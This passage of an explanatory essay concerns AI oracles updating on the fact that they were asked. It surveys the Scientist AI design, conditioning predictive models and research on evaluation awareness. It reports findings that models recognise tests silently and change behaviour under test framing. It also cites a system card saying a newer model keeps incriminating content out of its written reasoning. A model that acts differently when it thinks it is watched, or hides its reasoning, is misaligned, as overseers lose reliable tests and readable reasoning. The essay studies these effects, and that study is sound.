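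Applying the same treatment to questions means dropping P(A | X, K) and P(A | not-X, K) from Bayes' rule. Alice's chance of having won goes back to one in a million. For the regulator's bank, the oracle ignores the clue but keeps the damage from the leaked inquiry, so it gives the same answer as for a bank picked at random:

P(X | K, do(A)) = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 3%

Ortega and colleagues' rule for language models treats the words a model generates as interventions and the user's words as ordinary observations, from which the model can infer things such as the user's intentions. They do not apply their method to questions, and under this rule a question would count as evidence.

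The difference is justified because the model picked its box without knowing where the prize was, so no longer treating that choice as evidence corrects an error. But Alice's question does depend on whether she won, so an oracle that treats it as an intervention is answering about an imaginary Alice who would have asked whether or not she had won.

The oracle also needs a causal model. In the regulator's records, about 11 percent of the banks it asked about failed, compared with 0.5 percent of the others. If the inquiries did no harm, P(X | K, do(A)) is 1.1 percent. If the regulator chose banks at random and the leaks caused all the extra failures, the probability is 11 percent. The records are the same in both cases, so more records would not help. Ortega and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about learning from recordings of an expert. If the recordings leave out what the expert knew,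 a model cannot learn from them how to treat its own actions, even if they include every possible sequence of events.

An experiment can separate the two. If the regulator inquires about randomly chosen banks and lets the inquiries leak as usual, about 3 percent of them will fail. Training an oracle on those banks would teach it the intervention answer. As before, developers should choose questions independently of outcomes, but here they actually have to make the inquiries.

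Ortega and colleagues recommend treating an event and its intervened version as two different symbols, which a model has to learn separately. Developers could do this by adding a marker to the training questions they choose at random and leaving the mechanics' questions unmarked. The oracle would learn to answer 10 percent to marked questions and 53 percent to unmarked ones. A mechanic who wanted the prior answer could then add the marker. The oracle would have learned the marker's meaning from its scores, unlike that of an ordinary disclaimer. The marker would stop working if the oracle could tell the mechanics' marked questions from the developers'.

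An oracle that treated everything in a question as an intervention would ignore too much, as would one that took a disclaimer too literally. An oracle has to separate the information in a question from the fact that someone asked it.

### What the Scientist AI predictor conditions on

Bengio and colleagues build a similar separation into their proposed Scientist AI predictor. Each query has two parts, a context x and a statement y. The predictor estimates the probability of y given x and D, a fixed set of training records:

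P(y | x, D)

Direct measurements, the results of computations and proved statements are recorded as facts. Almost everything else is recorded as something somebody said, with the source and date. For example, when a flat-earth society says that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the predictor learns only that the society said so, and still has to estimate whether the claim is true.

In this formula, the query specifies which probability the predictor returns, but the predictor does not condition on the fact that someone submitted the query. For each training record, the paper's model includes a variable for which statement was selected, so the predictor can account for how people collected its data, but the model has no such variable for queries.

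If x describes the lottery and y is "Alice's ticket won", the correct output is one in a million, even if Alice typed the query. This follows from the definitions given by Bengio and colleagues, though they do not discuss the query update.

The predictor also keeps no memory of earlier queries. If Dora, Emil and Fay each held one of three lottery tickets and asked for their chance of winning, each would be told 1/3, whatever order they asked in. More generally, the ideal probabilities for a complete set of mutually exclusive possibilities add up to one if the context is the same for each query. Bengio and colleagues do not expect a real predictor ever to represent a fully consistent set of probabilities, so its answers would only come close to this ideal.

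An asker who wants the updated answer can include in the context x the fact that the question was asked. If x includes only the fact that the engine belongs to this garage, the ideal answer is 10 percent. If x also includes the fact that a mechanic asked an oracle about the engine, the ideal answer is 53 percent, provided the training records show when mechanics ask.

Bengio and colleagues do use interventions, but for the answers the system releases. To handle the answer effect, they follow Ortega and colleagues in requiring the predictor to treat a released answer as set from outside, which means it can affect later events but is not evidence about earlier ones. Heitzig treats the oracle's own answer the same way.

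Treating the release of an answer as an intervention also blocks an indirect form of the query update. The system releases an answer about a bank only if someone asked about that bank. A predictor that treated the release as ordinary evidence could therefore infer that the regulator was worried and raise its estimate, even if the query never mentioned the regulator. To get the 3 percent figure, however, the predictor would also have to treat the regulator's inquiry as an intervention. Bengio and colleagues require this only for released answers, although the training examples they suggest might teach the predictor to handle other interventions too.

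### How the question could get back in

The definitions keep the question out only if the rest of the system does too. Bengio and colleagues suggest that recording untrusted text as something somebody said could help protect the predictor from malicious instructions hidden in that text. If the software around the predictor did this with users' messages, it might add "Alice asked whether her ticket had won" to the context, which would make the ideal answer 1 in 2,000 again.

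Leaving such records out can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose Adam, the prisoner from the earlier puzzle, enters "Ben will die" in the context as a plain fact. The predictor will give the naive answer, a 1/2 chance that Adam lives. If he instead enters "the jailer told me that Ben will die", along with his request to the jailer for a name, the predictor can account for how the jailer chose the name. It will answer 1/3 if it has no evidence that the jailer prefers one name to the other. An asker therefore has to record what other people said as their statements, while keeping the fact that he is asking the predictor out of the context.

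Training could also lead a predictor to update on the question it is asked. Every training record is a statement that turned out to be true, so a simple learner rewarded for giving high probabilities to recorded statements might learn to treat any statement put to it as probably true. A model can learn to say yes to questions written from news reports in much the same way. The ideal predictor avoids this because it accounts for how the records were selected. But Bengio and colleagues specify what the training objective must achieve and give no complete method for achieving it.

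They acknowledge other gaps. They have no finished algorithm for turning ordinary text into the two kinds of records, and their accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. Some assumptions behind those claims rest on informal arguments. Their safety argument does not cover malicious queries or groups of interacting predictors.

They also do not intend to start from an existing language model, though they say experiments with one could provide useful evidence. Such a model has already learned from a lot of text in which people had reasons for asking, and further training might not remove everything it inferred from that text.

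### The price of ignoring the question

An oracle that ignores being asked discards true information. Suppose an engine failure costs $1,000 and a $200 part will prevent it, so replacing the part makes sense if the chance of failure is above 20 percent. For the 95 engines that mechanics ask about, an oracle that ignores the question gives a 10 percent chance of failure. A garage that uses this estimate without adjusting it replaces nothing and loses $50,000 when 50 of the engines fail. If the oracle had given the actual failure rate of 53 percent, the garage would have replaced all 95 parts for $19,000.

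A mechanic who knows why he asked may lose nothing, because he can factor in that evidence himself. People who can't quantify their reasons for asking lose information, as does anyone who, like the hospital manager, sees only the oracle's answers. With the Scientist AI predictor, they could recover the information by adding to the context that someone had asked, but they would have to know this and remember to include it.

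The people running an oracle may also need the clue that a question provides for safety. In Bengio and colleagues' design, the predictor also serves as a *guardrail*, and the system withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would make a specified harm too much more likely. This check can consider past queries. Someone who has asked about a bank's alarms, its vault and its guards' shifts is more likely to be planning a robbery than someone who has asked about only one. The guardrail can use that pattern to decide whether to answer, without changing the probability that the system would report.

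## Does the problem grow as the oracle becomes more intelligent?

*The Observer Effect for belief measurement* concedes that an extremely smart oracle might be able to tell the real question from the decoys. It adds that by then it would be hard to stop the oracle from updating on anything, so the asker would have bigger problems than the oracle updating on the question.

Whether the query update grows with intelligence depends on what the oracle gets better at. An oracle that understands people better can infer more from being asked, which changes the likelihood ratio. But if it gets better at understanding the subject of the question, such as engines, its prior answer is closer to the truth and it has less to learn from being asked.

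### Understanding the asker

If Bob had never noticed that lottery winners like to talk about winning, he would have used a likelihood ratio of 1 and told Alice one in a million. As he learns more about people, his ratio can move further from 1. Decoys would also protect Alice less if he learned to pick out her real question, because that would in effect raise r, the share of real questions in the decoy formula.

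Sometimes a better understanding of the asker brings the likelihood ratio back to 1. Suppose two mechanics each service half the engines in a garage where 10 percent of engines will fail. The careful mechanic asks the oracle about every engine. The busy one asks about half of those that will fail and 5 percent of the rest. An oracle that can't tell the mechanics apart has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 and gives both of them a 14 percent chance of failure. A smarter oracle recognises them by how they write, so it tells the careful mechanic 10 percent and the busy one 53 percent.

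The careful mechanic now gets the prior answer, but averaged over both mechanics, the smarter oracle learns more about the engines from being asked. In general, if the asker's identity is independent of X, identifying the asker can't reduce the average information the oracle gets from whether someone asks.

### Understanding the subject

A question can't tell the oracle more than it has left to learn. In information theory, this limit is

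I(X; A | K) ≤ H(X | K)

The left side is the average information about X that the oracle gets from seeing whether someone asks. The right side is the *entropy* of X, a standard measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits. An oracle whose prior answer is 10 percent has 0.47 bits left to learn, while one whose prior answer is 0.01 percent has only 0.0015 bits.

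The average change in the oracle's probability is also limited in percentage points. Suppose people asked the question whenever X was true and never otherwise. From a prior of p, the oracle's probability would rise by 1 − p when X was true and fall by p when it was false, an average change of 2p(1 − p). That is 18 points for a prior of 10 percent, but only 0.02 points for a prior of 0.01 percent. A less reliable clue would change the probability less on average.

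These are averages over all occasions, including those when nobody asks. A single surprising question can still have a large effect. A question with a likelihood ratio of 10,000 would raise a prior of 0.01 percent to 50 percent. But if the oracle's beliefs are accurate, a shift this large from that prior can happen on at most 2 occasions in 10,000.

Knowing more about the subject can also bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1, for example when the oracle already knows from a sensor about the knock that made a mechanic ask.

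### Three oracles and a sound engine

Now suppose a mechanic hears a faint knock in an engine that is actually fine, and asks how likely it is to fail. X is false, so any increase takes the oracle further from the truth. The figures for these three oracles are invented:

| Oracle | Prior answer | Likelihood ratio | Answer when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: has the average failure rate and little idea why people ask | 10% | 1.2 | 12% |
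| Middling: has the same failure rate but understands mechanics | 10% | 10 | 53% |
| Strong: understands mechanics better still and has detailed records of this engine | 0.01% | 50 | 0.5% |

The shift is about 2 percentage points for the weak oracle, 43 for the middling one and 0.5 for the strong one. The strong oracle's likelihood ratio is five times the middling oracle's, but its prior odds are about 1,100 times lower. If it had understood mechanics well enough to have a likelihood ratio of 5,000, it would have answered 33 percent. So the shift shrinks at high levels of intelligence only if the oracle's knowledge of engines improves faster than its knowledge of mechanics.

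The strong oracle can still mislead someone who counts the evidence twice. Suppose its ratio of 50 comes entirely from inferring that the mechanic heard a knock. If he takes its answer of 0.5 percent as a baseline and multiplies the odds by 50 again for the knock, he gets 20 percent. The question raised the strong oracle's answer by only half a percentage point, but it multiplied the odds by more than it did for the middling oracle.

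Alice's ticket is different, because Bob can't deduce from general knowledge whether it won. However intelligent he is, his prior answer stays at one in a million unless he learns the result. If she did win, his answer can keep rising as he better understands how she behaves. With a ratio of 500 he says 1 in 2,000, and with a ratio of 50,000 he says about 1 in 21. He would be certain if her manner completely revealed the win.

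The same is true of any fact that the asker knows and the oracle can't learn any other way, such as what a patient has told only her doctor. But if Alice asks about next week's draw, and the draw is fair, even a perfect understanding of Alice gives Bob no reason to change his answer, because nobody knows the result yet.

Making an inference from the question and leaving it out of the answer are separate abilities, and the claim that a very smart oracle would be hard to stop from updating treats them as one. A smarter oracle might also be better at working out what it would have said before the question was asked. The evidence from language models told to ignore later events is not encouraging. Li and colleagues found that when all the models reasoned step by step, the three reasoning models still had larger gaps than the others (0.097 against 0.067). But some remedies, such as asking about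 every engine on a fixed schedule, don't depend on the oracle's cooperation.

### Guessing where a prompt came from

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) discuss a similar kind of inference in language models. They treat a language model as a predictor of the text its developers might collect. A prompt is an observation, so the model has to infer what could have produced it before predicting what comes next.

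What a model infers depends on what else it has learned, so a better-informed model may reach a different conclusion rather than hold the same one more confidently. In one example, a model reads that Evan Hubinger has moved out of the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family. A model that had learned he grew up in the Bay Area might instead infer that there had been an earthquake.

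If a prompt describes something very unlikely, the model may conclude that someone wrote it to get a prediction. Hubinger and colleagues consider using a second model to filter out prompts that look fake. They doubt this would work, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. For instance, someone faking a news page from the future can't supply the factors of a very large number that nobody has factored yet, but a model could check any factors on the page by multiplying them.

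They have more hope for a model that recognises a prompt as a prompt but still predicts what would follow if the text were genuine. This resembles asking Bob what he would have said before Alice asked. They expect developers to work on the problem anyway, because a model that only guessed how a user's prompt would continue would not be very useful.

Their main worry is about requests for work beyond human ability. They give the example of an exceptionally strong game of chess. In 1990, the players would most likely have been brilliant people, but by 2022 a strong enough game almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, a model given the title of a paper that solves a problem no human could solve may infer that an AI wrote it, and then predict what that AI would write. If that AI is hostile, the prediction could be dangerous.

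This could happen even if the model considers such an AI unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives a 1 in 1,000 chance that a powerful AI already exists and would certainly write the paper, and a 1 in 100,000 chance that people would write it. Once the model sees the title, it considers an AI author about 100 times as likely as a human one. Part of this effect comes from changes in the world and doesn't depend on how capable the model is. For example, a chess game is stronger evidence of a computer player now that computers play better.

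They illustrated the inference with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3.5. They gave it the heading "The future of AI" and set the temperature to zero, so that it always chose the most likely next word. The model wrote a bland article about job losses and misuse. When they added "This article was written by" to the end, the model continued with "an AI writer". When they put the same words directly after the heading, with no article in between, it continued with "Sophia".

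Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model may have noticed that the article read like the work of an AI. Other explanations they mention are that the phrase might appear at the end of an article mainly when the author is an AI, and that training might have made the model more likely to call itself an AI. When they tried again later, they got different outputs even at zero temperature. "Sophia" is also the name of a well-known humanoid robot, so the two answers may not be as different as they look.

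### Recognising a test

Researchers have since measured a related ability much more carefully, because safety tests are less informative if models can tell that they are tests. A model that recognises a test has inferred something about why someone sent the prompt, which is the first step in a query update.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of leading models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 413 records of models taking tests and 333 records of people using models for real tasks, such as coding. Twelve models read the records and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether the conversation was an evaluation. For each model, the researchers chose the questions from a list of 20 that worked best on a sample of the records.

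They report the results as an *AUROC*, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each commercial family:

| Developer | AUROC, oldest to newest model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.76, 0.88, 0.89 |
| OpenAI | 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 |
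| Google | 0.76, 0.87 |

The trend looks clear, but each family includes only a few models. Anthropic's lowest score is from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, so the effects of size and release date can't be separated. Li and colleagues found that all the models tended to rate Claude's conversations as closer to real use. In a separate experiment, differences in which model had produced a conversation explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, although they should have explained none.

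The models also had to say whether each record was a test, which may have led them to consider a possibility they would otherwise have missed. Li and colleagues therefore treat the scores as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. This assumes the models answered honestly.

Models can sometimes also identify what a test is for. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 often understood the precise purpose of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. That is closer to what Bob does, since he needs an idea of why Alice is asking.

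### Does the ability grow with size?

Anyone can download open-weight models, so researchers can compare different sizes within a family and examine their internal activity. In *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models with 0.27 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They trained probes to detect from a model's internal activity whether it was being tested or in real use, and found that the best probe's performance rose with model size along a smooth curve called a power law.

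They left out the Qwen family, citing unusual results and reports that Qwen models had been trained on some benchmarks. Their appendix shows that Qwen's scores did not rise with model size as expected.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, returned to Qwen and tested more sizes within each family. For Qwen 2.5, the best probe's AUROC rose from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.690 at 7 billion and was 0.730 at 32 billion. For Gemma 2, it fell steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion to 0.586 at 27 billion. Manek found no sign that the models had memorised the test questions, which weakens the case for excluding Qwen.

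A probe can also find a distinction that the model doesn't use. In Manek's experiment, the highest probe score, 0.873, came from the smallest Llama model. When asked directly, that model gave a usable answer for only 60 percent of the prompts, and 50.8 percent of those were correct.

Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models directly whether each of 500 chats was a test. The models' AUROC rose by only about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. The best model, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier experiment. Training models to follow instructions made more difference, adding 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. Turning on a model's reasoning mode did not reliably improve the score.

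Much of this success came from the format of the prompts. A multiple-choice question with labelled options looks like part of a test, whatever its purpose. To separate format from purpose, Nayan and colleagues also used 5,733 prompts that included real requests that looked like tests and tests that looked like casual chat. On these prompts, the best score fell to 0.622. Gemma 2 9B, which had scored 0.676 on the chats, fell to 0.508, so its earlier score apparently depended on little except the format.

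Larger models may rely on different clues to recognize a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had six small models explain why a prompt seemed to be a test. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, more than 90 percent of the reasons concerned the format or artificial details such as made-up websites. In models with around 12 billion parameters, that share was about 60 percent, and about 35 percent of the reasons concerned the prompt's purpose or memories of known benchmarks.

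A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but another measurement gave a similar result. Singh and Chaudhary estimated how much each word or word fragment contributed to a model's judgement that a prompt was a test. The most influential 5 percent accounted for about 70 percent of the total in Phi-3 Mini and about 45 percent in the larger Phi-3 Medium. The larger model therefore seems to take more of the prompt into account.

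This change in the clues matters more for query updates than the overall scores do. A model that only recognises multiple-choice formatting would learn nothing from Alice's plainly worded question, but a model that considers why somebody would send a prompt might learn something from it.

### Recognising a purpose without acting on it

A model that infers why someone is asking may not mention it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on six open-weight models and found that all six models distinguished tests from real use internally, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. They then ran each model three times on each of 1,000 prompts from an honesty test. For every model, at least 93.9 percent of outputs contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted which outputs would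 contain such a sign.

Newer commercial models mention tests more often. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned them significantly more than earlier Anthropic models, but that this awareness had so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as one limit on what its alignment tests can show. It also reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Reading a model's reasoning may therefore become an even less reliable way to tell whether it has updated on a question.

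Telling models why someone is asking can change how they respond. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests, with and without a statement that a grader would assess the response. The statement reduced average compliance from 18 to 13 percent. In another experiment, describing a situation as hypothetical instead of real reduced one model's outright refusals from 16.5 to 10.7 percent. But these prompts stated the purpose, so the models did not have to infer it. Of 15 correlations between the paper's different measures, the only significant one was a strong correlation between how well a model recognised tests and how much the framing of a request affected it.

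### From recognising a test to changing a forecast

None of these studies measured whether being asked about an event changes the probability a model assigns to it. For that to happen, the model must infer why someone is asking, work out what that reason implies about the event, and adjust its answer. The benchmarks measure only the first step, and they often give the model a long conversation to examine, whereas a question to an oracle may be a single sentence.

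The size of that first step can be estimated roughly by assuming that a model's ratings of tests and of real use follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.76 then corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 for a typical test, and 0.89 corresponds to about 4.5. The ratio is how many times more likely the model's rating is for a test than for real use. These ratios do not yet show whether the engine will fail.

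Recognising test questions could even reduce the query update for ordinary users. Suppose half the questions an oracle receives come from a test set written from news reports, where the answer is yes half the time. The other half come from users asking about similarly specific events, of which only 1 percent happen. An oracle that can't distinguish test questions from users' questions answers 25.5 percent to everyone. For a typical user's question, an oracle that distinguishes them with an AUROC of 0.76 answers about 20 percent, and one with an AUROC of 0.89 answers about 10 percent. An oracle that always distinguishes them correctly answers 1 percent.
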